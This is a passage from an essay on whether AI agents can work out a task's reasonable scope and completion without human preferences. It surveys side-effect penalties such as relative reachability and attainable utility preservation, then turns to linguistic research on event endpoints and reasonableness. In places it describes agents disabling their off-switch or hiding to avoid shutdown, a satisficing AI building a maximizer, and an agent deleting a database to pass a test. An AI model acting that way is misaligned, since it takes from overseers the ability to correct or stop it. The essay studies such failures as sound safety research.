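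When an agent is uncertain whether it has succeeded, its stopping point again depends on how heavily effort is penalized. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose goal is to paint one car pink. Like the broomstick filling the cauldron, it can always make success slightly more probable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the job has gone wrong, each round of checking and touching up halves that chance, and success is worth 1. If the penalty for each round is 0.01, the agent does three rounds and stops. If the penalty is a thousandth of that, it does 13. The penalty does restrain the agent, but the smaller it is, the further the agent goes past the point where a person would call the car painted. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI may have no notion of effort at all, in which case it would lack even this restraint.

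Satisficing doesn't fully solve the problem. If the aspiration level rises as search gets easier, as Simon proposed, an agent that can search with very little effort will keep raising its standard. A fixed level avoids that but still lets the agent choose an extreme plan. Arbital adds that a satisficing AI might build a second AI that maximises, since that could be an easy way to meet its goal. A penalty on only the first AI's effort gives it no reason to limit the second AI's effort.

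Some purposes come with a threshold that any competent learner could find. A plank has to reach across a ditch, and a bird needs a certain amount of energy to live until morning. A learner that knew the purpose could work out the threshold from physics or biology, without asking anyone. Other purposes have no such threshold. A kitchen floor gets cleaner with every pass of the mop, and a learner would have to know something about the people who eat there to know which pass was enough for them.

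## Can reasonable scope be defined without human preferences?

A learner that can't tell how clean the owners of a kitchen want the floor might still work out that it shouldn't flood the kitchen to clean it, because a flooded kitchen is no use for anything else. Perhaps we could define scope the same way, by looking at what else people or agents could do with the things around them. Then we wouldn't need a list of what people value, and a learner could find the limits of a request by direct convergence. The two main attempts at this are an informal argument about how the parts of a plan fit together and a family of formulas that penalise side effects.

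### Why a cook spares the oven

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a January 2025 essay by Wentworth and Lorell, makes the informal argument with the example of a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cook has run out of cocoa powder, and if the oven melts while the cook is out getting more, there will be no cake. The cake is a terminal goal, which the cook wants for its own sake. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means to the cake. It therefore comes with limits that nobody has to write down, such as not smashing the eggs on the way out.

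A chef whose terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success has more to protect. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so almost any tool or ingredient might matter. Other chefs are also working on different dishes, so after using some eggs, the chef should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or say where they are. On this account, staying within scope includes being predictable as well as not breaking things.

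Wentworth and Lorell then try to extend this restraint to everyone. Many jobs in the restaurant require clean plates, empty counter space and money. If those were the only things that nearly every job required, a chef who kept them available would interfere with almost nobody, whatever they were trying to do. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the same might hold for the whole world, in which case an agent could do without a terminal goal and simply avoid obstructing the subgoals that most goals share. They hope such an agent would also be corrigible, which means roughly that people could correct it or switch it off.

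### Does the restraint extend to strangers?

The first objection in the replies is that the other chefs already want the same thing. Two agents that know they share a goal have an obvious reason to cooperate, and the essay grants that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. One reply predicts that without a shared goal, the agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for nearly any purpose.

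According to the essay, the agent would build batteries and computers only where this didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of other goals, and would leave them easy for others to use. On this view, each instrumental goal is a problem to solve under constraints, and those constraints should be roughly the same whatever the terminal goal is. If they are, we can keep the constraints and discard the terminal goal they came from.

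The answer depends on whose goals we include. One commenter recalls a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought it was harmless because nobody was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Another points out that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Clean counters help with almost every dish but are bad for cockroaches, so the constraints converge only among goals that already have similar requirements.

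These constraints also fail between enemies. An army wants to reduce what the other side can do, and a commenter argues that the case for restraint therefore fails in warfare and law enforcement. Some large disruptions are worthwhile even among allies. A head chef who closes the restaurant to add seats stops the other chefs from cooking, although the renovation serves the goal they share. An agent that treated the constraints as absolute could never renovate. One commenter expects that strict constraints would paralyse an agent, and would rather have it stop and ask someone whenever an action looks unusually hard to reverse. This seems sensible, but it relies on the human judgment that the argument was meant to replace.

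Few people have directly tested whether the constraints converge. One commenter repeatedly split instrumental goals into smaller ones to see whether the pieces looked like natural abstractions. They didn't, though the commenter later decided the examples weren't much evidence either way.

### Limits as prices

Another proposal in the thread replaces constraints with prices. An agent directing too many robots to plan all their movements together could set internal prices for iron ore, an hour of a robot's time, and even noise and air pollution. Each part of the plan could then use whatever was worth its price. Staying within scope would mean paying for the resources you use and the inconvenience you cause others. The essay's defenders accepted this picture and restated their hope as a claim that many different goals would lead to the same way of dividing up property rights.

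Assigning relative values to gains and losses works well for the renovation, which should go ahead if the new seats are worth more than the lost weeks of cooking. It also works for the earlier example of the agent with one failing test to fix, which should tidy the file if clean code is worth more than the time a colleague would spend reading the changes. But the cautious team would value reading time more than the tidy team would, and the agent needs to know which team's values to use.

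Economic theory doesn't settle this. A commenter who knows the mathematics explains that, under fairly general assumptions, any efficient way of allocating scarce resources corresponds to some set of market prices. But many allocations are efficient, including very unequal ones, and each may have its own prices. The result also assumes, among other things, that how much one person wants something doesn't depend on who else has it. When that isn't true, even a group with fixed wants can have several possible sets of prices. For example, if two social networks each become more useful as more people join, everyone could end up on either one. Prices therefore give a reason for having a limit and show what it might depend on, but we can't use them to locate the limit until we know whose wants count and for how much.

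### The idea of low impact

The second attempt starts from the amount of change an agent causes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its job, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. With a good definition of R, even a very powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips would make a few more paperclips and otherwise change very little.

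Low impact is hard to define because everything has some impact. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots and not biscuits. Alice wins narrowly. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because any small thing could have swung such a close election. They want to rule out important impacts, so they need a way to define what is important.

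One of their suggestions is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. This is a real step towards a definition without human values, since changes in Dhaka's air pressure can be a useful warning even if nobody cares about the air pressure itself. The method is much less useful for detecting small harms. In another example of Armstrong's, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if it's ordinary water, but it might be a special kind that the owner needed.

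Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed one of the main impact measures, said in an interview with AXRP (2021) that such a measure probably can't be useful without information about human values. Yudkowsky's *Safe impact measure* (2015) had already defined the measure by reference to people, requiring it to capture changes to "every variable a human might care about".

### Counting what the agent can still do

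Later formulas look at the options an agent leaves open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing. A state is a full description of the situation. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states x:

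d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If we ignore travel time and chance, R(s, x) is 1 when the agent can get there and 0 when it can't. The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

In an invented example, a room is a three-by-three grid with a vase on the middle square, and stepping onto that square breaks the vase for good. While the vase is intact, the agent can be on any of the other eight squares. Once it is broken, the agent can be on any of the nine, so there are 17 states in total. An agent that hasn't broken the vase can reach all 17, but afterwards it can reach only 9. Compared with standing still, breaking the vase therefore has a penalty of 8/17, or about 0.47, and walking around it has none.

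Suppose the agent has to cross from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side, and every step has a penalty of 1. The straight route takes two steps and the route around the vase takes four. The agent will go around if 0.47 × β is more than 2, so β must be above 4.25.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later gave a reason for counting states this way in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The paper argues that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and we don't yet know what. We are in almost the same position as the chef who doesn't know tomorrow's orders. The paper treats every state as an equally likely future goal, and compares how well the agent could reach each one with how well it could have reached it by following the baseline. In worlds without randomness, this gives the agent the same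 incentives as relative reachability.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)|

Qi(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could expect to get for auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ is doing nothing. The agent then maximises

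R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is now the reward for the task, λ is the weight and scale(s) is the sum of the values Qi(s, ∅). In the room with the vase, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the top right corner, and each is worth 1. Ignoring travel time, breaking the vase cuts the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 2, so the agent loses λ/2.

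This formula also penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve the auxiliary goals. A penalty on losses alone would miss an agent that hides to avoid being switched off, because hiding preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose.

### What happened in the grids

Early experiments used tiny grid worlds. In one that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2018, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer path pushes it somewhere it can be moved from. A simple penalty for making the baseline state hard to reach failed with every baseline, because neither push can be completely undone and both therefore got the maximum penalty. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led the agent to take the longer path, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable.

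Turner and colleagues used five grids to test whether an agent would trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, undo its own work or interfere with something already under way. The agent using attainable utility preservation passed all five tests when it had a model of its world for planning ahead. A version without such a model disabled the off-switch, as did an agent using relative reachability.

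The most interesting result for natural abstractions is that the auxiliary goals were random. The researchers had expected that, if goals had little in common, it would take an enormous number of them before one resembled avoiding side effects, but five were enough. This supports the chef's reasoning, since whatever spoils one goal tends to spoil many others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) went further with tests on SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels and many chances to cause damage. These tests used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a network trained on random exploration and was not picked by hand.

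But people had already decided what the grids contained. A random goal can protect a crate only if the description of the world includes crates, and these descriptions included little besides the agent and the one or two objects each test was about.

### Compared with what?

Both formulas need a baseline, and each of the three usual choices leads to some bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares its effects with | What can go wrong |
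|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shop, and the wind knocks over a vase |

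The sushi and belt examples come from gridworld experiments that Krakovna and colleagues ran in 2018, and they concluded that the stepwise baseline was best. The door example is a counterexample from their 2020 paper. Once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline treats the open door and a broken vase as the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore went back to comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise baseline is still in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which penalises only harmful changes.

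Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Closing the door is welcome because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but putting the vase back is unwelcome because the point of the job was to save it. The agent has to know what the job was for to tell the two actions apart.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car hardly counts as a side effect. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to choose a suitable baseline for each kind of task. Krakovna told AXRP that there may be no elegant answer. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still lists three candidates, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses others, including the result of always handing the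 decision to a human, which puts human judgment directly into the baseline.

### Which futures, and in how much detail?

The penalty also depends on how we describe the world. If the description of the room with the vase records only where the agent is, there are nine states, all of them remain reachable, and breaking the vase carries no penalty. If the description also records whether the agent has disturbed the dust on each square, entering a new square makes some states permanently unreachable. The route around the vase crosses four new squares and the straight route crosses two, so the agent would receive a larger penalty for sparing the vase than for breaking it.

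Krakovna proposes making the description as coarse as possible while keeping the differences that people care about. An agent that learned to do household jobs might pick up suitable features, such as vases and their colours, and the penalty could use those. This is the strongest link between scope and the natural abstraction hypothesis. If vases are natural abstractions and positions of dust grains aren't, a learner might arrive at a sensible description without human input. That description still wouldn't establish that a vase matters more than a cardboard box. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, learned from human feedback.

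Attainable utility preservation has the same problem with its list of goals. If the two auxiliary goals in the invented room were to reach two different corners, breaking the vase would again carry no penalty. These methods also preserve the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and a person's options may be quite different. A robot that can climb through windows loses no options by blocking a door, but a person might.

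A more detailed understanding of the world can make matters worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent with a very good physics model could foresee that almost anything it does will change the weather. An impact regularizer would then penalize it heavily for every ordinary movement, which would give it a reason to do nothing. To avoid this, the agent would have to treat some changes in the weather as unimportant and a hurricane as important.

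### How much should a side effect cost?

The weight of the penalty, β, determines which side effects are worth causing. In the invented room, β has to be above 4.25 for the agent to walk around the vase. Suppose the agent has a second job, to stand on the middle square, which it can't do without breaking the vase. If the job is worth 10 and takes one step, the agent will do it only if β is below about 19, so a weight of 10 would work for both jobs. But if the second job is worth only 2, β has to be below about 2.1, and no single weight works for both.

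Turner and colleagues describe the weight loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the stated reward might be wrong. Designers commonly start with a high weight, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer could jump straight from a weight that produces inaction to one that permits damage. In the 2018 grid experiments, Krakovna's team tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty on each grid and kept the one that did best on a hidden score. That score represented what the designers really wanted, so human preferences helped produce the results even though the formula contained none.

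*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes this choice more explicit by placing a version of the attainable utility penalty above the task in a ranked list of goals. Its proofs require only that the auxiliary goals be varied, which is a point in favour of defining restraint without human values. But ranking the penalty above the task is itself a strong judgment about how much the task is worth.

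Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after acceptable ones. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes down to a target the user sets. In tests on software tasks and on games with ethical choices, the actual rates closely matched the targets. The method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, one of which can rate whether an action stays in scope. Someone must also define what counts as a bad outcome. These changes make the penalty more practical, but scope is now an input to it rather than a result.

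For language-model agents, the question has so far come up mostly in evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One proposal for pricing these agents' side effects, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), leaves the boundary to a contract. The contract lists the parts of the world that count, such as financial ledgers and messages to third parties, and specifies how quickly and cheaply an agent must be able to reverse a change for that change to be exempt.

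### Large effects that people want

Even a perfect measure of the size of a change would treat good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions. A penalty on the mass of waste would favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so for free.

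The same problem arises with the effects the task is meant to have. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, many people will live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. These are enormous changes from any baseline in which the AI did nothing. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the baseline could reset once the task is complete, so that later effects of the cure would no longer count, but called this "a bit hacky". It would also require the agent to know when the task is complete, so we would need one of the four concepts, completion, to define another.

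### Back to the failing test

The agent with one failing test can work out much of its reasonable scope without human preferences. If it made the test pass by deleting a database that has no backup, it would rule out many later tasks, and either formula would penalise the deletion heavily under almost any reasonable description of the system. An agent from a very different civilisation would have the same reason to leave the database alone, provided it expected to use the system again. So learners could plausibly converge directly on the form of scope and on inputs such as reversibility and the number of options lost.

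If an assistant rewrote the whole date module, a penalty for lost options would be close to zero, because the project's history keeps the old version and anyone can restore it in seconds. The cautious team would still object, because a colleague would lose an afternoon reading the new code. We could add the colleague's time to the description of the world, since nobody can get an afternoon back. But we would then have to decide how much an afternoon is worth compared with a better module, and the cautious and tidy teams would give different answers. If the user had asked for the rewrite, the same change would be in scope for both teams.

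## Do people everywhere recognise when a task is complete?

Research on language and perception partly supports the view that completion is more likely than scope to be a universal concept. People seem to share the idea that some events, such as laying a table or posting a letter, have a built-in end that anyone can see. But where they place the end depends on what the person doing the task wants.

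### Events with a built-in end

Playing the *Moonlight Sonata* ends with the last note, but a pianist can stop at any moment and still have played the piano. Linguists call an event with a built-in end bounded and an event without one unbounded. Verb phrases for bounded events are telic, and those for unbounded events are atelic. As Ji and Papafragou explain in *Is there an end in sight?* (2020), adding a length of time shows the difference in English. We say "she played the sonata in an hour" but "she played the piano for an hour".

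Whether an event has a built-in end can depend on the action or on the object. Stacking a deck of cards has such an end, but shuffling it doesn't. Blowing a bubble is over once the bubble has formed, while blowing bubbles can go on indefinitely. An event can also have an end that nobody intends, as when a lake freezes overnight.

Both kinds of description can fit the same stretch of time. A programmer might fix a failing test in ten minutes, and a colleague might describe those ten minutes as working on the date module. Fixing the test has a built-in end, but working on the module could continue indefinitely.

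### Recognising boundedness without words

People seem able to recognise boundedness in a language they have never learned, which suggests that it isn't only a feature of English grammar. Strickland and colleagues tested this in 2015 with English speakers who knew no sign language. According to Ji and Papafragou, participants tended to match signs that had a visible boundary with telic verbs such as "decide", and signs without one with atelic verbs such as "think". Sign languages themselves tend to follow this pattern, and Krebs, Wilbur and colleagues (2023) note that it appears in unrelated sign languages.

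Non-signers don't guess every such pattern correctly. Several sign languages turn verbs into nouns by repeating the movement and making it smaller. In *The iconic motivation for the morphophonological distinction between noun–verb pairs*, Pyers and Emmorey (2022) asked non-signers to match signs from American Sign Language with pictures. The non-signers associated repeated movement with actions, the reverse of the real pattern. Their failure on this similar test makes the success with telic signs more impressive.

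Instead of signs, Ji and Papafragou used videos of a girl doing everyday things at a table. Each bounded event was paired with an unbounded one of the same length, such as folding a handkerchief with waving it, or eating a pretzel with eating cereal from a large bag. During training, a red frame surrounded the bounded videos for half the participants and the unbounded videos for the other half. Participants then decided whether new videos could have a red frame, so guessing would give 50 per cent correct. Each version of the experiment had 40 students.

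| Version | Correct when the frame marked bounded events | Correct when it marked unbounded events |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos in contrasting pairs | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| Training videos shown singly | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Half the test videos cut to their first quarter | 85.0% | 73.8% |
| Counting during training | 82.5% | 68.1% |

The third version tested whether participants were recognising boundedness or had only learned that the frame went with videos in which the girl finished something. They did about as well when they saw only the start of an event, such as the first bite of a pretzel, as when they saw all of it, so they were recognising that the event had an end to reach, whether or not she reached it. In the fourth version, participants counted upwards in twos from a three-digit number, which made it hard to describe the videos to themselves. They did worse than before but still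 much better than chance, so they probably weren't relying on silent descriptions in English.

Unbounded events were harder in every version, and without contrasting pairs the participants did no better than chance. Ji and Papafragou argue that a built-in end gives viewers something to compare across very different events, while unbounded events share only the lack of one.

Young children show the same imbalance. In *Boundedness Supports Children's Event Representations* (2024), Ji and Papafragou gave 40 four- and five-year-olds a similar task, with a star instead of a red frame. The children got about 79 per cent right when the star marked bounded events and 56 per cent when it marked unbounded ones, which was not reliably above chance. They too recognised bounded events from the first quarter of a video.

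In another experiment in that paper, some participants learned that a girl liked videos with a blurred middle, and others that she liked videos with a blurred end. With bounded events, children and adults together identified her preference 87 per cent of the time if she liked a blurred middle, but only 75 per cent if she liked a blurred end. People seem to find it harder to believe that someone would want to miss the end of a bounded event, such as the moment when a balloon is finally full. With unbounded events, the figures were 81 and 80 per cent.

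Viewers could recognise an end from the first quarter of a video, which resembles part of the redundancy condition for natural latents because one piece of the data reveals the kind of event. But the viewers already knew what people do with pretzels and teddy bears. A learner without that knowledge might see the first sleeve go onto a teddy bear and have no reason to expect a second. These results therefore fit convergence through people at least as well as direct convergence.

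### English and Mandarin speakers

The students and children in these experiments all spoke English, which usually requires speakers to show whether an event has a built-in endpoint. An English speaker has to choose between "stick a sticker" and "stick stickers", but a Mandarin speaker can say *tie tie-zhi*, literally "stick sticker", for both. If people learned to notice endpoints from grammar, Mandarin speakers might notice them less.

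In *Do Cross-Linguistic Differences Influence Event Perception?*, Ji and Papafragou first asked 30 speakers each of English and Mandarin to describe the videos. English speakers used telic phrases for 91 per cent of the bounded events, while Mandarin speakers used atelic phrases for 54 per cent of them.

The second experiment hardly involved language. It used a method from Ji and Papafragou's *Boundedness in Event Cognition* (2022), in which participants watch for a brief blur in a video. The blur has nothing to do with what the girl is doing, so people are more likely to miss it when they are paying attention to the event itself. In this experiment the blur lasted 0.03 seconds and came either halfway or four-fifths of the way through the video. Among the 128 participants, 64 for each language, those who watched bounded events noticed 95 per cent of the midway blurs and 84 per cent of the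 late ones, while those who watched unbounded events noticed 93 and 95 per cent respectively. The pattern was similar in both languages. *Representation of event boundedness in English and Mandarin speakers* (Ji and Papafragou, 2026) also reports that speakers of the two languages gave similar ratings of how likely an event was to have a natural endpoint.

This is good evidence that people can notice an approaching end even if their grammar doesn't require them to mention it. It is much weaker evidence about people everywhere, because the participants in the blur experiment were students at one American and one Chinese university, watching the same girl handle familiar objects. Language may also affect memory. Ji and Papafragou cite a 2021 study by Santin and colleagues in which Spanish and Mandarin speakers both remembered completed events best, but Spanish verbs seemed to help memory more.

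### Killing someone who doesn't die

"I killed him, but he didn't die" is a contradiction in English, but its closest equivalent in Mandarin can be true. Guéron and Vogeleer, in *Non-culminating accomplishments*, discuss an example from the linguist Leonard Talmy in which the verb *sha*, usually translated as "kill", can be used even if the victim survives. Talmy suggests that it means something closer to attacking a person with intent to kill. A speaker can assert that the victim died by adding a second verb, *si* ("die"). Linguists have reported similar uses in Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Thai and two Salish languages of western Canada, among others.

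English has milder cases. You can wash a shirt without getting it clean, but you haven't cleaned a table if it is still dirty. Meanings can also change over time. In 1762 Voltaire could write that people had assassinated the king of Prussia and missed him, which you can't say in modern French.

Languages differ in whether these verbs assert that someone reached the end, but their speakers may still agree on what the end would have been. A speaker who says that the man didn't die after being attacked knows which result was missing. The verbs therefore aren't good evidence that some languages lack a shared idea of completion.

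A verb can normally describe an action without its expected result only if the person was trying to achieve that result. In French, you can say that a doctor treated you even if you didn't get any better. Using the same verb for a stay at your sister's sounds odd if the stay did you no good, because a stay has no intentions. Demirdache and Martin, in *Agent control over non culminating events*, separate cases with no result at all from those with a partial result, and consider the possibility that the agent's control matters only when there is no result at all.

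The paper *Non‐culminating accomplishments* describes another way a job can be both done and not done. A sentence can be true at a coarse level of detail while something remains undone at a finer one. For example, most people would accept that someone had read the newspaper even if they had skipped the small advertisements, but a proofreader who skipped them would not have finished. The level of detail required depends on the purpose, even when the words and the newspaper are the same.

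The wording of an agent's report on the failing test therefore matters. If the agent reports that it debugged the function, the test might still fail, just as a washed shirt might still be dirty. If it reports that it fixed the test, the test should pass, though the user may need more than that.

### What the orange is for

In *Agents' goals affect construal of event endpoints*, Mathis and Papafragou tested whether knowing a person's goal changes when people consider that person's task complete. Participants read a sentence about what someone wanted, saw a picture of a partly finished task, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Did she peel the orange?" for a partly peeled orange. Other people had judged the tasks in these pictures to be about 27 per cent complete on average.

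In the first experiment, people answered yes 49 per cent of the time when a small amount of progress would serve the goal, such as using the orange as a garnish, and 35 per cent of the time when the goal was just to peel the orange. Wanting to eat the orange for breakfast made no difference compared with wanting to peel it, perhaps because you can eat an orange with some peel left on. Mathis and Papafragou therefore ran a second experiment, with 42 people, using goals that required the job to be finished completely. For example, Jesse wanted to eat the orange but was allergic to the skin. People answered yes 55 per cent of the time for goals that needed only a little progress, 40 per cent for the plain goal and 28 per cent for the strict one.

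The effect remained when the job was nearly done. For pictures that people had judged about 70 per cent complete, 79 per cent of answers were yes with the plain goal and 66 per cent with the strict one. The easier goal made no reliable difference here, since most people already counted the job as done.

The state of the orange still affected answers more than the goal did. In a combined analysis of the last two experiments, the odds of a yes were 8.6 times higher for the more complete pictures than for the less complete ones, and about 4 times higher for the easy goals than for the strict ones. People also still disagreed when they were given a goal. In the second experiment, 45 per cent of answers were no even when the partly finished job was all that the goal required.

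Mathis and Papafragou conclude that goals affect how people conceive of the event itself. They contrast this with a theory that defines events by changes in objects, which happen whether or not anyone is watching. However, the goal stayed on the screen while participants answered, so some may have taken "Did she peel the orange?" to mean "Did she peel it enough?" The result would then tell us less about perception, but it would still show that people use a task's purpose to decide whether it counts as done.

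### When is the failing test fixed?

A request to fix one failing test describes a bounded event, and even programmers with very different views would probably agree that it has an end. That end could be when the test first passes, when a colleague approves the fix, or some point in between. Each of these is a definite change in the project, and a learner that understood software could list them without studying the user.

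To choose among them, it would need to know what the fix is for, because the same one-line change to the same code could be enough for one purpose and not for another. If the user is showing the program to a visitor in an hour and only needs the right number of days on the screen, the first passing test is enough. If the function calculates interest on loans, one wrong day in a leap year could cost money, so the job isn't finished until someone has checked those dates too.

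Once the learner knows a task's purpose, facts about the world may determine what else completing it requires. Jesse's allergy means that all the skin has to come off, and the rules for leap years determine which dates need checking. In other cases, completion also depends on custom. The cautious and tidy teams could both want a reliable date module and still disagree about whether a fix is complete while the variable names are confusing. So people may well converge on a general idea of completion, and on purpose as one of the things it depends on, without converging on what counts as complete in a given case.

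### Shared biology or structure in the world?

Even the agreement on form comes entirely from human beings, whose similar brains and bodies could explain why they notice the same endpoints. Malaia (2014) reviews evidence that the brain updates its memory when it identifies an event's boundary, and suggests that this may have influenced the grammar of human languages. Guéron and Vogeleer likewise think linking actions to goals is hardwired in the human mind.

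The sign-language results are especially open to this explanation. *Sign language encodes event structure through neuromotor dynamics*, a study of Austrian Sign Language, found that signers move and use their muscles differently when they produce telic and atelic signs. English speakers might recognise a telic sign because they also know what it is like to bring an arm movement to a stop.

In *Boundedness in Event Cognition*, Ji and Papafragou suggest that viewers track whether an event has a built-in end because they constantly predict what comes next. Waving a handkerchief is easy to predict because each moment is like the last. Folding one passes through distinct stages, and what happens at the end is the hardest part to predict. Any learner that predicts events, human or not, might therefore treat built-in ends as special.

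A good test would be to train a system to predict videos that contain no people, then check whether it treats the ends of bounded events differently. It might well pick out the moment when a lake finishes freezing, but that wouldn't tell us whether it would also pick out the last button on a teddy bear's coat.

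## Do cultures share an idea of the reasonable amount?

Watching television, unlike folding a handkerchief, has no built-in end, so people have to judge how much is enough. American jurors often make a similar judgment when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, and judges tell them very little about what "reasonable" means. Legal scholars disagree about whether it means what people usually do or what they ought to do. Kevin Tobia argues in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018) that ordinary people combine the two.

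### Between the average and the ideal

In the first of Tobia's three experiments, 48 people gave a reasonable quantity for each of 20 things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal quantities that other people had given in an earlier study of what counts as normal. People in the earlier study thought the average was 4 hours of television a day and the ideal was 2.3, while the mean answer for a reasonable amount in Tobia's experiment was 3.2.

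The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 things. When another 59 people answered the same questions while imagining they were on a jury, it fell between them for 18. The third experiment asked 217 participants 13 questions closer to real legal disputes, and the reasonable amount was in between for 11 of them, with or without the jury setting. For example, people thought that defendants wait an average of 17 weeks for a criminal trial and should ideally wait 7. They put the reasonable wait at 11 weeks, or a little under 10 if they were thinking as jurors.

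Tobia also tested how well the average and the ideal predict the reasonable amount. In the jury version of the first 20 questions, the average alone explained 87 per cent of the variation between questions, the ideal alone explained 90 per cent, and the two together explained 98 per cent. These figures are high partly because any sensible answer is in the thousands for daily calories and in single digits for television. The gain from using both predictors is more informative, but it almost disappeared in the third experiment when there was no jury setting, because the ideal alone predicted nearly as well as the two together.

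One exception, how often people clean their homes, is close to the question of when a floor is clean enough. People thought that the average person cleans their home 5.6 times a month and that the ideal is 6.8. The reasonable number was 4.1, lower than both, and the legally reasonable number was 7.9, higher than both. The groups were small, but the jury setting seems to have greatly raised the amount of cleaning people considered reasonable.

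### Ten countries

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. Each of the 2,351 participants answered all 33 of the earlier questions and was randomly assigned to give either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount throughout. The researchers compared the three groups' medians, or middle answers, in each country.

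In Lithuania, the reasonable median lay between the other two or equalled one of them for every question. It did so for 97 per cent of questions in Germany and Poland, 94 per cent in Colombia, Spain and the United States, 91 per cent in Italy and the Netherlands, and 85 per cent in Brazil and in a separate group of 53 Polish legal experts. In India it did so for only 30 per cent.

The amounts themselves varied a great deal, as these examples show.

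| Question | Country | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | Brazil | 27.5 | 15 | 10 |
| | Lithuania | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| | Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Books a person reads in a year | Poland | 3 | 12 | 24 |
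| | Spain | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Hours' notice from a landlord | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The Italians considered twenty loud events a year reasonable, which is well above even what the Americans thought was average. Tobia and colleagues suggest that people in these countries use the same two criteria but apply them to different circumstances. On this view, the criteria would be the same everywhere, but the amount considered reasonable would vary by society.

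The evidence for shared inputs is stronger than the evidence for different settings. Within each country, participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions, so the groups should be comparable. The countries are much harder to compare. The Colombians were students who took part for extra credit. The Lithuanians were mostly men and had a mean age of under 20, while the Dutch came from a survey panel and had a mean age of 46. Tobia and colleagues warn that differences in samples and translation could explain some of the gaps, and they don't claim that the gaps reflect national attitudes.

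The study also couldn't test whether people everywhere believe there is a reasonable amount, because participants were asked for one in every question. It doesn't show how far someone can depart from that amount before their behaviour becomes unreasonable, either. An American who thinks 10 loud events a year is reasonable might put up with 15 before complaining, and the football club needs to know the higher number.

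### Knowing the inputs isn't enough

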